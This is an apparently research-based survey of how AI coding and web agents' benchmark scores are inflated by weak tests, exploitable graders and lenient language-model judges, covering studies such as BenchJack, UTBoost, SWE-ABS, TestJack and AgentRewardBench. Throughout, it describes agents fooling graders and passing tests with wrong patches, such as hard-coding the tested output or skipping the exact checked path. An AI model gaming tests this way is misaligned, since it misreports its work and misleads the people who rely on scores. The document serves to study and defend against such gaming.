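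Zhong and colleagues' work on KernelBench gives more direct evidence. They had one agent attack the grader and another repair it, in alternation. In one version, the attacker, Gemini 3 Flash, could not see the grading code, and repairs made for one task were not applied to others. After two rounds, the attacker found no more successful attacks. On a matrix-multiplication task, however, Claude Opus 4.7 still fooled the repaired grader in 61% of attempts, the same rate as before the repairs, while the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 76% to 20%. When Gemini 3 Flash could read the grading code and repairs were shared across tasks, the rates for both stronger models fell to 0%. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, this second version reduced the rate at which Gemini 3.1 Pro fooled the grader only from 39% to 17%.

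A failed attack is weak evidence that a grader is sound, especially if the attacker is weaker than the agents being scored. Zhong and colleagues expect models of the same generation to find similar exploits, so an attack by a current model is a reasonable test of current scores. Giving the attacker the grading code makes the test stricter.

Reviewers who read the code without attacking it can also miss many vulnerabilities. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues used a checklist to assess SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench and OSWorld, and found no vulnerabilities in any of them. They called SWE-bench Verified's evaluation process "secure". BenchJack later successfully attacked all three benchmarks.

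Blocking a known attack is not enough either. After a coding agent patched the ten benchmarks, almost all of BenchJack's original attacks failed. BenchJack then wrote new ones that passed 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 228 of the 241 in Terminal-Bench, so an auditor who reran only the old attacks would have wrongly concluded that both benchmarks were fixed.

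## Adding tests that wrong patches fail

An agent's incorrect patch can also pass without any attack on the grader, because tests check only some of the inputs a program must handle. Researchers have studied this problem in automatic bug-fixing programs for more than a decade. They call a patch *plausible* if it passes the available tests and *correct* only if it does what the task requires. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to coding agents.

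A patch can pass the hidden test for the SWE-bench task django-11133 without fixing the bug. Django mishandled `memoryview` objects, which can carry binary data from a PostgreSQL database. The reference fix converts the contents of any such object to bytes. The hidden test puts the word "memoryview" into one of these objects and checks that Django returns the same word. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 for patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. One patch passed by returning the word "memoryview" for every `memoryview` object. With that patch, a website that kept its pictures in the database would send visitors the word "memoryview" instead of each picture.

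Agents write such patches in ordinary runs too. Rajan also examined passing patches that another team had used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. One skipped any path containing `root[4]['b'][2]`, the exact path that the test checked.

Other wrong patches look more like honest mistakes. In seaborn-3010, the issue asked for a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The test removed values from the same rows of both x and y. An agent's patch dropped missing values from each column separately, which works when both columns are missing the same rows, as in the test. If only x is missing a value, the columns end up with different lengths and the function raises an error.

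### Re-grading old submissions

An auditor can catch wrong patches by adding tests for the missing cases and grading the old patches again. The agents don't have to be rerun, because SWE-bench's maintainers publish many of the submitted patches. But Wu and colleagues point out that adding tests to a fixed set of patches can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. A lower score is therefore no evidence that the new tests are good, since a test that rejected every patch would lower it the most. The auditor also has to show that the newly rejected patches are wrong.

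For *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), three researchers manually compared 251 passing patches from SWE-agent, running GPT-4, with the reference fixes. They blamed weak tests for 78 of the passes (31.08%): 32 patches were incorrect, 37 were incomplete, and 9 changed different files or functions from the reference fix. For another 82 passes (32.67%), the issue text or its comments contained the solution. The agent's score on the original SWE-bench fell from 12.47% to 3.97%.

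Weak tests account for less than half of that fall. The agent originally passed 286 of 2,294 tasks, and removing only the 78 passes due to weak tests would have left a score of 9.1%. Removing the 82 passes where the solution appeared in the issue text or comments lowers the score by another 3.6 points, although a solution in the issue text is arguably part of the task. The last 1.5 points come from 35 passes that the researchers excluded because the logs did not show that every test had passed. The paper also gives a corrected score of 5.49%, which counts those 35 passes.

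A new test can grade any later submission, while manual checking has to be repeated for each new agent. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests for each task. The system ran them on the reference fix and on the agents' patches that had passed the original tests, and flagged any task where the results differed. Two of the researchers then reviewed the flagged cases. They found that 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had weak tests, and that 92 of the 584 passing patches on those tasks were wrong.

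Some wrong passes came from a fault in SWE-bench's parser, the part of the harness that reads the test log to find each test's name and result. When Django's log spread one test over two lines, the parser mistook the description on the second line, "Regression for #9362", for the test's name. Parser defects had corrupted the test records of 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With a repaired parser and corrected records, 64 patches on SWE-bench Lite and 79 on SWE-bench Verified changed from pass to fail. The new tests and the repaired parser together exposed 169 wrong passes on SWE-bench Verified, so the parser was involved in nearly half of them. An auditor should check that the harness reads the existing tests' logs correctly before writing new tests.

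After these corrections, 18 of the 44 entries on the SWE-bench Lite leaderboard and 11 of the 45 on SWE-bench Verified changed rank. Amazon's agent had led SWE-bench Verified with 55.0%, ahead of the agent devlo with 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven passes and devlo lost three, which left both at 53.6%. Scores changed little, with no entry on SWE-bench Verified losing more than 1.6 points, and the ranks changed mainly because the agents' scores were so close together.

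### Mutation testing

UTBoost used GPT-4o to generate the missing test cases. *Mutation testing*, a technique from the 1970s, is a more systematic way to find them. The tester puts a small, deliberate error into a correct program and runs the tests. If they still pass, the altered program is called a surviving mutant, and the error they missed shows what kind of test to add.

In the task astropy-14365, the astronomy library Astropy reads a file format in which the word "NO" marks a missing value, and the issue asks it to accept the word in any mix of capital and small letters. The reference fix converts each word to capitals before comparing it with "NO". A mutant accepts only "NO" and "no", and it passes the existing tests because they use only those two spellings. A test with "No" would catch the mutant and any agent's patch that makes the same mistake.

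*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) automated this for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 first wrote tests for the code around each fix, then created up to two mutants per task and added tests to catch the mutants that still passed. If a mutant behaved just as the reference fix did but failed a new test, the test was too strict and the system loosened it. Three language models voted on whether each mutant behaved differently from the reference fix, because GPT-5 did not always make the change it described. One mutant differed from the reference fix only by a missing comment.

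The researchers then re-graded 11,041 patches that had passed, from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%), and the agents' scores fell by 14.56 points on average. The tests rejected at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. Without the mutants, they did so on 198 tasks, and scores fell by 11.30 points on average. UTBoost's tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches, so an auditor relying on them would have thought the benchmark nearly sound.

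| Agent | Original score | Re-graded score | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1st to 5th |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2nd to 1st |
| TRAE, June 2025 version | 75.2% | 58.0% | 7th to 18th |
| Sonar Foundation Agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.0% | 64.2% | 8th to 2nd |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 71.8% | 61.2% | 20th to 11th |

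A benchmark can be harder without having stronger tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where the best agent's original score was only 45.89%, the same method lowered scores by 16.46 points on average.

It's less clear how many of the 2,184 rejected patches are wrong. The researchers inspected the new tests and found that those for 53 tasks required details specific to the reference fix. In pytest-7205, for example, the reference fix happened to limit some displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required the same limit, though the issue did not. The researchers corrected these tests by hand. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches and scores fall by 11.22 points on average.

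The researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and found 47 with faulty logic and 35 with incomplete fixes. None of their six categories was for correct patches, so the sorting is weak evidence that the rejections were justified. Some rejections are debatable. In django-10973, 25 patches failed because they did not convert a numeric database password to text. The issue, as the paper summarises it, asked only for a different way of passing the password to another program.

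The new tests also miss errors. *Probe to Generate* (2026) compares another system for adding tests with UTBoost on ten leading agents. The other system rejected 329 passing patches and UTBoost rejected 129, with only 14 patches in common. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined each passing patch on three newer benchmarks. The SWE-ABS method caught only 9.9% of the wrong passes they found. The true share of wrong passes on SWE-bench Verified could therefore be above or below 19.78%.

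Mutation can also test graders that check results instead of code. Terminal-Bench-Science asks agents for scientific results, such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps. For 40 of its tasks, Rajan corrupted the reference solution's outputs in known ways, for example by scaling the numbers, shuffling the rows or replacing values with NaN ("not a number"). This produced 780 mutants without using a language model. Rajan then ran each mutant through the task's real grader.

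Five of the 40 graders accepted clearly wrong output. Four of them accepted values that were scaled or corrupted beyond the stated precision. The fifth checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it accepted a table in which NaN had replaced every location the agent was supposed to find.

Rajan also had an agent attack this benchmark. The agent finished 61 tasks, including four of the five with loose graders, and passed none, so an auditor who used only the attack would have missed those four graders. The agent was looking for a way to pass without doing the work, whereas the mutants tested whether the grader would accept a wrong answer from an agent that had tried to do it.

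### What an attack rate measures

An auditor can ask a model to write wrong patches instead of waiting for agents to submit them. Rajan did this for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all from Astropy and Django. The model received the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, with a warning not to reproduce that fix. It could propose up to three patches per task.

Rajan checked whether the passing patches were wrong. A script first discarded copies of the reference fix. Another model then wrote a small program for each task that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan compared each remaining patch's results with the reference fix's. A task counted as vulnerable if a passing patch gave a different result on any input. Claude Sonnet 4 had passed on 14 tasks, but on three of them only with the correct fix. That left 11 vulnerable tasks, or 22.4%. Without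 this check, the rate would have been 28.6%.

With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the rate rose to 57.8%.

| Attacker | Saw part of the reference fix | Tasks with a passing patch that differed on any input | Tasks where it differed on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, one run | Yes | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | Yes | 57.8% | 21.8% |
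| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | No | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. More attempts also raise the rate. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 28 or 29 vulnerable tasks in each of the three runs where it saw part of the fix, but 35 in the three runs combined. To compare two benchmarks, an auditor would have to use the same attacker, with the same information and the same number of attempts.

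The last column is the stricter measure. A patch that behaves differently from the reference fix is more likely to be wrong if the difference occurs on an input the issue describes, since a patch that differs on some other input may just be a different valid solution.

The attacker found fewer wrong patches when it didn't have the reference fix, partly because it often wrote a correct patch instead. Of its 91 passing patches, 28 matched the reference fix. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes may be the right repair, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 may also have reproduced some fixes from its training data.

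These rates don't show how much weak tests have inflated agents' scores. In the 134 public submissions that Rajan examined, agents passed the 28 tasks found vulnerable in Claude Sonnet 5.5's first run 28.6 points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. This gap probably overstates the effect of weak tests, because the model could expose them only on tasks where it could get some patch to pass, and other agents tend to pass those tasks more often too. The 32 tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed in any way, even with the correct fix, showed almost the same gap, 27.1 points. After Rajan combined the three runs and allowed for this bias, only a modest effect of weak tests remained.

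### Testing the new tests

A test written to reject a wrong patch may also reject a correct one. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests and first ran each one on the reference fix, which failed 65 (61.9%) of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. Similar tests from another run show how this happens. One was for Django's `escape()` function, which turns special characters into HTML codes, but the test passed only if the function turned the codes back into characters. Another supplied the same argument twice and crashed. Newer models may write better tests, but an auditor has to run the tests to find out.

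Asking a language model to review the tests did not solve the problem. In four versions of the experiment, the model judged 92 times that a test would block the wrong patch. Running the tests on both patches could check 61 of these judgments, and 31 of the 61 were correct.

| Result on the reference fix | Result on the wrong patch | Verdicts | What the test does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | 31 | Blocks the wrong patch, as the judge concluded |
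| Pass | Pass | 16 | Blocks nothing |
| Fail | Not needed | 14 | Rejects the known correct fix |

In the version that skipped the first run on the reference fix, the judge reported that seven of eight vulnerable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

A new test should be kept only if the reference fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it. A test that crashes or doesn't run counts as a failure. Rajan later applied this rule to 324 patches from SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data that model reviewers had judged wrong, and got a working test for 290 of them.

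The auditor must also make sure that each test runs against the intended patch. Two faults in Rajan's own software had gone unnoticed because neither produced an error message. One caused several repair runs to use the wrong file, in which 19 of the 20 target patches differed from the ones Rajan had verified. The other caused the software to apply only the parts of a patch that fitted the code and run the tests anyway.

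Even a test that meets both conditions can be too strict. The 42-character test for pytest-7205 passes on the reference fix and would fail on a wrong patch that displayed longer text, but it also fails on correct patches with a different limit. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried generated tests on 82,579 agent patches for 619 tasks. The best system wrote tests that failed on the old code and passed on the reference fix for 59.29% of tasks. Its tests also passed on all the sampled correct patches and failed on all the sampled incorrect ones for only 9.21% of tasks.

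The 9.21% may be too low, because Lu and colleagues used each benchmark's official tests to decide which patches were correct. If those tests wrongly passed a patch, a new test that rejected it would count as mistaken. An auditor can avoid this by also running each new test on a few different patches that people have read and judged correct.

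## Examining each passing patch

Even careful tests, if written before anyone has seen a submission, cover only the mistakes that their author foresaw. A task from the programming benchmark DeepSWE shows this. The research group Epoch AI describes the benchmark as 113 original tasks, each with a hand-written grader that checks the program's observable behaviour. The task is to add a new cookie store to HTTPX, a Python library for making web requests. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website gives a client to send back later, and a cookie marked Secure must travel only over encrypted connections. The store must also import cookies from an older type of container.

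*TestJack* (Yao et al.) describes a patch by Claude Opus 4.7 that passed all the official tests but imported cookies through a function with no setting for Secure. Every Secure cookie therefore lost its Secure mark on import and could be sent over an unencrypted connection. The tests missed this because the only cookie they import is an ordinary one. They do check that the store withholds a Secure cookie from an unencrypted request, but only for a cookie that came straight from a website.

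No test author can try every combination of features, but an auditor who has the patch can see how this agent handled imports and write the one test that exposes the fault. The drawback is that the auditor has to examine every new submission.

### Running two patches on the same inputs

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) began with an easier check. The researchers took 877 passing patches from three agents and ran every test file in each repository, not only those that SWE-bench Verified uses. They ignored tests of coding style. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference fix passed, and the agents' scores fell by 4.5 points on average. These tests already existed, so an auditor should run them before writing new ones.

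The researchers then built PatchDiff, which looks for inputs on which an agent's patch and the reference fix behave differently. PatchDiff first traces the existing tests to find functions that lead to the changed code. It then gives a language model, GPT-4o mini, both patches and the relevant code, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch and keeps it only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

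One of these tests exposed a wrong patch for sympy-22714, a bug in the mathematics library SymPy. When automatic evaluation was off, SymPy wrongly rejected a point with real coordinates as having imaginary ones. The agent CodeStory fixed this by making SymPy skip the check whenever evaluation was off, but SymPy then also accepted points whose coordinates were imaginary. PatchDiff's test tried to create such a point. The reference fix correctly raised an error, and the agent's patch did not.

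PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). A difference doesn't prove that a patch is wrong, so the researchers reviewed 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong (28.6%) and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51 (66.2%).

The task matplotlib-25311 shows why so many patches remained undecided. Matplotlib, a plotting library, crashed when a user tried to save certain figures, because Python could not store the canvas, the object the figure is drawn on. The agent's patch left the canvas out when saving and set it to empty when the user loaded the figure. The reference fix makes the canvas available after loading. The person who reported the issue asked only for the crash to stop, so the reviewers could not tell whether a correct fix also had to restore the canvas.

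If the 77 patches are typical, about 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong, and the agents' scores are 6.4 points too high (the paper's abstract gives 6.2). This estimate includes the patches that only the existing tests caught, and it counts patches as correct when the issue text cannot settle whether they are. Counting all those undecided patches as wrong would nearly triple the inflation, to about 18 points.

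### Tested, required and reference behaviour

TestJack, which Yao and colleagues released in October 2026, automates the judgement that PatchDiff left to people. It starts from three sets of behaviour. Let *T* be the behaviour that the official tests check, *R* the behaviour that the task requires, and *G* the behaviour of the reference fix. In a well-made task,

*T* ⊆ *R* ⊆ *G*.

The tests check only part of what the task requires, while the reference fix does everything required plus some things its author happened to choose. The 42-character limit in pytest-7205, for example, was one such choice. A wrong pass breaks a requirement that the tests don't check. PatchDiff searches for any difference from the reference fix, including in those choices, which explains why it finds so many differences that reviewers can't classify.

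Some tasks have faulty tests or reference fixes. If the tests require something outside *R*, such as the function name in pylint-4551, correct patches fail. If the reference fix lacks a required behaviour, a valid test of that behaviour fails on it, so TestJack discards the test and a patch with the same fault passes the audit.

### How TestJack audits one patch

In one audit, TestJack used an agent running GPT-5.5 to examine a patch by GPT-5.6-sol that had passed a SWE-Bench Pro task. The task asked agents to make Navidrome, a music server, record the image files belonging to each album.

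The auditing agent builds three copies of the repository: one with the submitted patch, one with the reference fix and one with neither. An official test that passes on the unrepaired copy is not evidence that the patch solved the task. The agent also turns the task text into a checklist of separately testable requirements, typically 15 to 60 according to its instructions. For each requirement, it records whether the official tests cover it and whether the patch appears to meet it. In the Navidrome task, the tests did not cover seven of eight requirements, including a new database column to hold the image paths.

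Next, the agent looks for faults in the patch by examining code that the official tests never run, searching for hard-coded answers, and using mutation testing. Navidrome's only grading test checked that a folder scan found `cover.jpg`, and it ran just 6.7% of the lines the patch added. GPT-5.6-sol's code referred to the new column but never created it.

For each suspected fault, the agent writes a test that must fail on the submitted patch and pass on the reference fix. Here, the test created a temporary database with Navidrome's set-up code and checked for the column, which was present with the reference fix but missing with the patch. Some of the repository's existing tests also failed on the patch because of the missing column, but SWE-Bench Pro does not run them for this task.

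A second agent then reviews each test against the task text alone. It must reject a test that checks for anything the text doesn't require, even something the reference fix does. If the agent accepts at least one test, TestJack *refutes* the pass.

The test result is more reliable than the judgement about what the task requires. Anyone can rerun the test on both copies and confirm that the patch and the reference fix behave differently, but whether the task requires the reference fix's behaviour still depends on a language model's interpretation of the task text. The Navidrome refutation is hard to dispute because the task text explicitly required a new column.

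A task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, is less clear. The function had to move readers' notes from one book record to another and report how many moves failed because of a conflict. GPT-5.6-sol's patch always reported one failure when there was a conflict, and the official test had exactly one conflict. This could be cheating or a literal reading of the task text, which described its own example as recording "one failure", so Yao and colleagues make no claim about intent. They rely more on other tests, which showed that the patch abandoned the whole update when it should still have moved the notes that had no conflict, and that a helper function could still delete notes.

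### A third of the passes

Yao and colleagues ran this audit on 4,487 passing runs from five benchmarks. TestJack refuted 1,545 of them (34.4%). Counting those as failures lowered the success rate across all 8,862 runs from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Passes audited | Passes refuted | Share refuted | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% to 25.8% |
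| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% to 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% to 74.4% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% to 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% to 16.5% |

DeepSWE accounts for four fifths of the refuted passes, so the overall figure of 34.4% mostly reflects that benchmark. The SWE-Marathon results come from only two tasks, so they are weak evidence about its other tasks.

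The paper does not break the results down by model, so readers can't tell whether the audit would change a ranking. Only the two SWE-bench rows cover a single model, because Yao and colleagues produced those runs with GPT-5.6-sol. The model's score falls by 6.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 15.0 on SWE-Bench Pro. The Verified drop is close to the 6.4 points that Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated for much older agents.

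Task length may explain part of the difference between benchmarks. A single broken requirement refutes a patch, and a long task has more requirements to break. If a patch has a 98% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, it will meet all of them about 90% of the time when there are five, but only about 55% of the time when there are 30. Patches on a benchmark like DeepSWE can therefore have a high refutation rate even if they do nearly everything required.

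### Auditing a sample and sharing the tests

Auditing every pass is expensive, so Yao and colleagues also tried a version that audits at most three patches per task. Before seeing any patch, an agent writes tests for requirements that the official tests don't cover. TestJack then randomly picks a patch that still passes, audits it in full, and runs any tests from that audit on all the other patches for the task.

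For the HTTPX task, 42 patches had passed. The tests written in advance rejected 11 of them. Full audits of three more patches produced four further tests, which rejected another 13. The fault with imported Secure cookies was discovered only during one of these audits.

Across DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, the cheaper version of TestJack cost 15.4% as much as the full audit and rejected 72.4% of the passes that the full audit had refuted. But it also rejected many passes that the full audit had accepted. On DeepSWE it rejected 1,822 passes, or 64.0%, and the full audit had refuted only 49.5% of those. The full audit would have refuted about 43.5% of the same number of passes picked at random, so the two versions agree only slightly more than they would by chance.

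Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear task descriptions. One DeepSWE task was to add a setting called `is_following_end` to a widget that displays a scrolling log. The description didn't specify whether the setting meant "the view is at the end" or "the view is at the end and will scroll automatically". All 30 audited patches followed the first reading, and the reference fix followed the second. A test based on the reference fix would have rejected all 30, although none contradicted the description.

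In such cases, TestJack counts a patch as wrong if it breaks a requirement that the task description states explicitly, however many models make the same mistake. If the requirement is only implied and more than half of the models skip it, TestJack attributes the failure to an unclear description instead of the patches. By this rule, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks had an unclear description. The rule is only a rough guide, since models can misread a task in the same way, or skip a clear requirement because no test checks for it. Yao and colleagues applied the rule to tests from the cheaper version, and their paper does not say whether they also used it to filter the 1,545 refutations from the full audit.

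The low agreement could also mean that the full audit missed real faults, in which case the true rate on DeepSWE would be higher than 43.5%. The full audit makes at most three attempts to write a successful test for each patch, whereas the cheaper version runs every shared test on every patch.

### Twelve wrong patches in 1,344

Rajan also audited DeepSWE and got a very different figure. The audit covered 1,344 passing patches from the five highest-scoring models whose patches could be downloaded. Rajan compared each patch with the reference fix, as in the SWE-bench Verified audit, and 542 gave a different result from the fix on a requirement stated in the instructions.

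Rajan then had Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 review the patches in two blinded screens and kept only those that both called wrong, which left 47. A stricter model review confirmed 12 of these, judged 20 harmless and left 15 undecided.

| Stage | Patches | Share of the 1,344 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Different result on a stated requirement | 542 | 40.3% |
| Called wrong by both models | 47 | 3.5% |
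| Confirmed by the stricter review | 12 | 0.9% |

Each of the 12 patches fails a new test that the reference fix passes. Rajan ran these tests on all 437 passing patches that the leaderboard's models submitted for the same eight tasks, and 31 failed. Nobody has reviewed the 19 additional patches. Rajan calls the count of 12 a lower bound.

The score depends heavily on which of the two audits is used. TestJack's refutations lower the success rate in its DeepSWE runs from 45.7% to 25.8%. If Rajan's 0.9% applied to the same runs, the rate would fall only to 45.3%.

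Rajan also audited the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2, where the agent's work is the final state of a computer. For eight entries, Rajan replayed the recorded actions to rebuild that state and compared it with the state the reference solution produces. Of the 142 rebuilt runs that passed the official tests again, 4 (2.8%) were wrong passes. In one task, agents had to write a program that draws random numbers from a given distribution. One submitted program failed on asymmetric distributions, but the grader tested it only on the bell curve, which is symmetric. Most of the 22 tasks in this audit had tests that checked few of the requirements, so the rate for the whole benchmark may be lower. The comparison may also have missed faults, which would make the true rate higher.

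### What counts as a wrong patch

In the two DeepSWE audits, Rajan found that 40.3% of passing patches departed from the reference fix on a stated requirement, and TestJack refuted 43.5%. Rajan's later reviews then removed 530 of the 542 departing patches, so much of the disagreement between the audits may be about how serious a departure must be to count against a patch. The similar percentages don't prove this, because the audits may have found different faults, and TestJack's figure already includes its reviewing agent's verdicts.

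The patch that lost the Secure mark is wrong by either standard, but the two standards can lead to different verdicts on another patch for the HTTPX task. The instructions allowed the store to send Secure cookies only over HTTPS. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 also allowed them over `wss`, the encrypted form of a protocol for two-way connections. This breaks a stated rule, and one of TestJack's tests rejects the patch. But because `wss` is also encrypted, a reviewer who asked whether the patch endangered anyone's cookies might call the difference harmless.

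In an earlier audit of patches used to train a coding model, Rajan's first reviewer used the label "harmless" for differences such as ordering, formatting and random draws, but these can still violate an explicit instruction. For example, a task may require sorted output because another program depends on the order.

Ordinary disagreement between reviewers seems too small to explain the whole gap. In that training-data audit, two models judged the same 169 patches, all of which differed from the reference fix on an input that the issue described. One model called 60 wrong and the other 88, with 56 in common. Switching reviewers there could raise the count by about half, whereas the two DeepSWE rates differ nearly fiftyfold. Both reviewers judged a third of the differing patches wrong in the training data, but only 9% on DeepSWE. Either the differences on DeepSWE were more often trivial or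 the screens there were stricter.

Counting the 15 unsure cases in Rajan's later stages as wrong would raise the rate to 2.0%, and counting all 47 would raise it to 3.5%, which still leaves a gap. Nearly all of the dispute concerns the 495 patches that at least one of the first two models did not label wrong.

The samples also differ. TestJack audited runs on DeepSWE 1.0 that the benchmark's makers had released, while Rajan chose top-scoring models on version 1.1, and these models may break fewer requirements. Rajan also left out tasks that had already been fixed or excluded, which may have removed some of the weakest tests. The change of version probably matters less. According to *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), most scores moved by only a few points, as the new version kept the same tasks, moved the grading to a separate container and removed some unreliable tests.

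### A review that could settle it

Neither audit compared its DeepSWE verdicts with human labels. To settle the dispute most directly, both teams could audit the same patches, and people could review a random sample without knowing which audit had flagged which patch. The sample should include patches that neither audit flagged, so that the review can find faults both audits missed. A sample of 100 patches would be enough to distinguish a true rate of 43.5% from one of 0.9%, because the estimate would fall within about ten points of 43.5%.

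The reviewers would have to decide separately whether the patch breaks a requirement that a careful reader would find in the task text and whether the fault would matter to someone using the program. If TestJack is right about the first question and Rajan about the second, both rates could be roughly correct, and readers could choose the one that fits their purpose. Whether a project's maintainers would merge the patch is a broader question, since they also care about style and upkeep. Reviewers should also judge some reference fixes without knowing that they are reference fixes. If they reject many of those, their standard is too strict or the tasks are faulty.

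Human review may still leave many patches undecided, as it did for two thirds of the patches Wang, Pradel and Liu examined. Their reviewers had only the issue text and the repository. DeepSWE's tasks are original, so the people who wrote them could explain what an unclear sentence was meant to say. Their answers should be used to clarify the task description for future runs, but they would be a poor reason to fail an agent that had reasonably read the original description differently.

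## Checking language-model judges of web and computer tasks

Many web and computer-use tasks have neither hidden tests nor a reference fix. Live websites change too quickly for fixed answers to stay correct. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older set of web tasks, and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions. Other tasks have several acceptable outcomes, and a checking script may not cover them all. A script that inspects the machine also can't check a recorded run if the machine no longer exists, as Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSReward*.

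Developers often use a language model to judge whether an agent succeeded or failed at a web or computer task. The judge reads the task, some screenshots and usually the agent's actions, reasoning or final answer. Its mistakes carry over into the agent's score, even if the agent doesn't try to manipulate the judge.

### How the same judge treats two agents

A judge's *recall* is the share of successful runs that it accepts, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of failed runs that it accepts. Its *precision* is the share of accepted runs that really succeeded. Suppose a judge has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20%, and grades 100 runs from each of two agents.

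| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 20 | 60 |
| Successful runs accepted | 18 | 54 |
| Runs that failed | 80 | 40 |
| Failed runs accepted | 16 | 8 |
| Score from the judge | 34% | 62% |
| Inflation | 14 points | 2 points |
| Precision | 18 of 34 (53%) | 54 of 62 (87%) |

The weak agent gains more because it has more failures for the judge to accept by mistake, so the gap between the agents shrinks from 40 points to 28. With this judge, an agent that succeeded on more than two thirds of its runs would score too low. Precision also depends on the agent, so precision measured on one agent's runs is a poor estimate of another's.

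### Two audits from 2025

For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks, then tested 12 language-model judges on the same runs. No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each one accepted were failures.

The benchmarks' own rule-based graders made the opposite mistake, rejecting nearly half of the successful runs. Their precision was 83.8%, but their recall was 55.9%. In one WebArena task, the agent had to name the national park closest to Maine's largest city. The rule required the exact text "Acadia National Park", so it rejected an agent that gave the park's name in a full sentence.

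| Agent on WebArena | Success rate by experts | By the GPT-4o judge | By the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

Both automatic graders ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts scored GPT-4o 9 points higher. An auditor who saw the two graders agree might easily have trusted their ranking. The judge inflated Qwen2.5-VL's score by 19.3 points but inflated the score of Llama 3.3, the weakest agent, by only 5.2. Its error rates therefore probably differed between agents, whereas the example above assumed they were the same.

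The other audit concerned WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses a language-model judge to score tasks on 15 live websites. Some developers had reported success rates close to 90% on it. Xue and colleagues built a new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites, and had people check every run by six agents. Success rates ranged from 28.0% to 61.3%, and OpenAI's Operator had the highest.

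The difference between 90% and 61% arose partly because the new tasks were harder, so it does not measure judge error. A simple agent that searched Google and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. The judge also contributed to the difference. When the researchers applied WebVoyager's judging method to the new runs, it often accepted failed runs because the agent's final answer contained invented claims.

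In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects by grading the same WebVoyager runs twice. GPT-5 scored 90.6% with the benchmark's judge and 71.0% with their own stricter judge. Fara-7B, a much smaller model, scored 74.6% and 37.9%. The stricter judge also rejects many successful runs, so the true inflation is probably smaller than these differences.

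A judge's overall score can also be accurate when some of its verdicts are wrong. WebJudge, built by Xue and colleagues, lists a task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots and then decides whether the agent succeeded. Running on OpenAI's o4-mini, it put the agent SeeAct's success rate at 30.0%, close to the 30.7% that people had found, but it disagreed with them on 14.7% of the runs. These figures imply that it wrongly passed about 21 runs and wrongly failed about 23, so the errors almost cancelled out in the score.

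### Error rates in 2026

Newer judges do more to find evidence. The Universal Verifier, the stricter judge that Rosset and colleagues built, writes a checklist from the task before it sees the run. For each item, it then picks the most relevant screenshots and gives those screenshots more weight than the agent's claims.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting the judge inspect the machine after the run. If the task was to save a note, the screen may show the right text even though the agent never saved it, so the judge also reads the file. It can count a requirement as met only on evidence of this kind, and the agent's statement that it finished is never enough. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the judge abstains.

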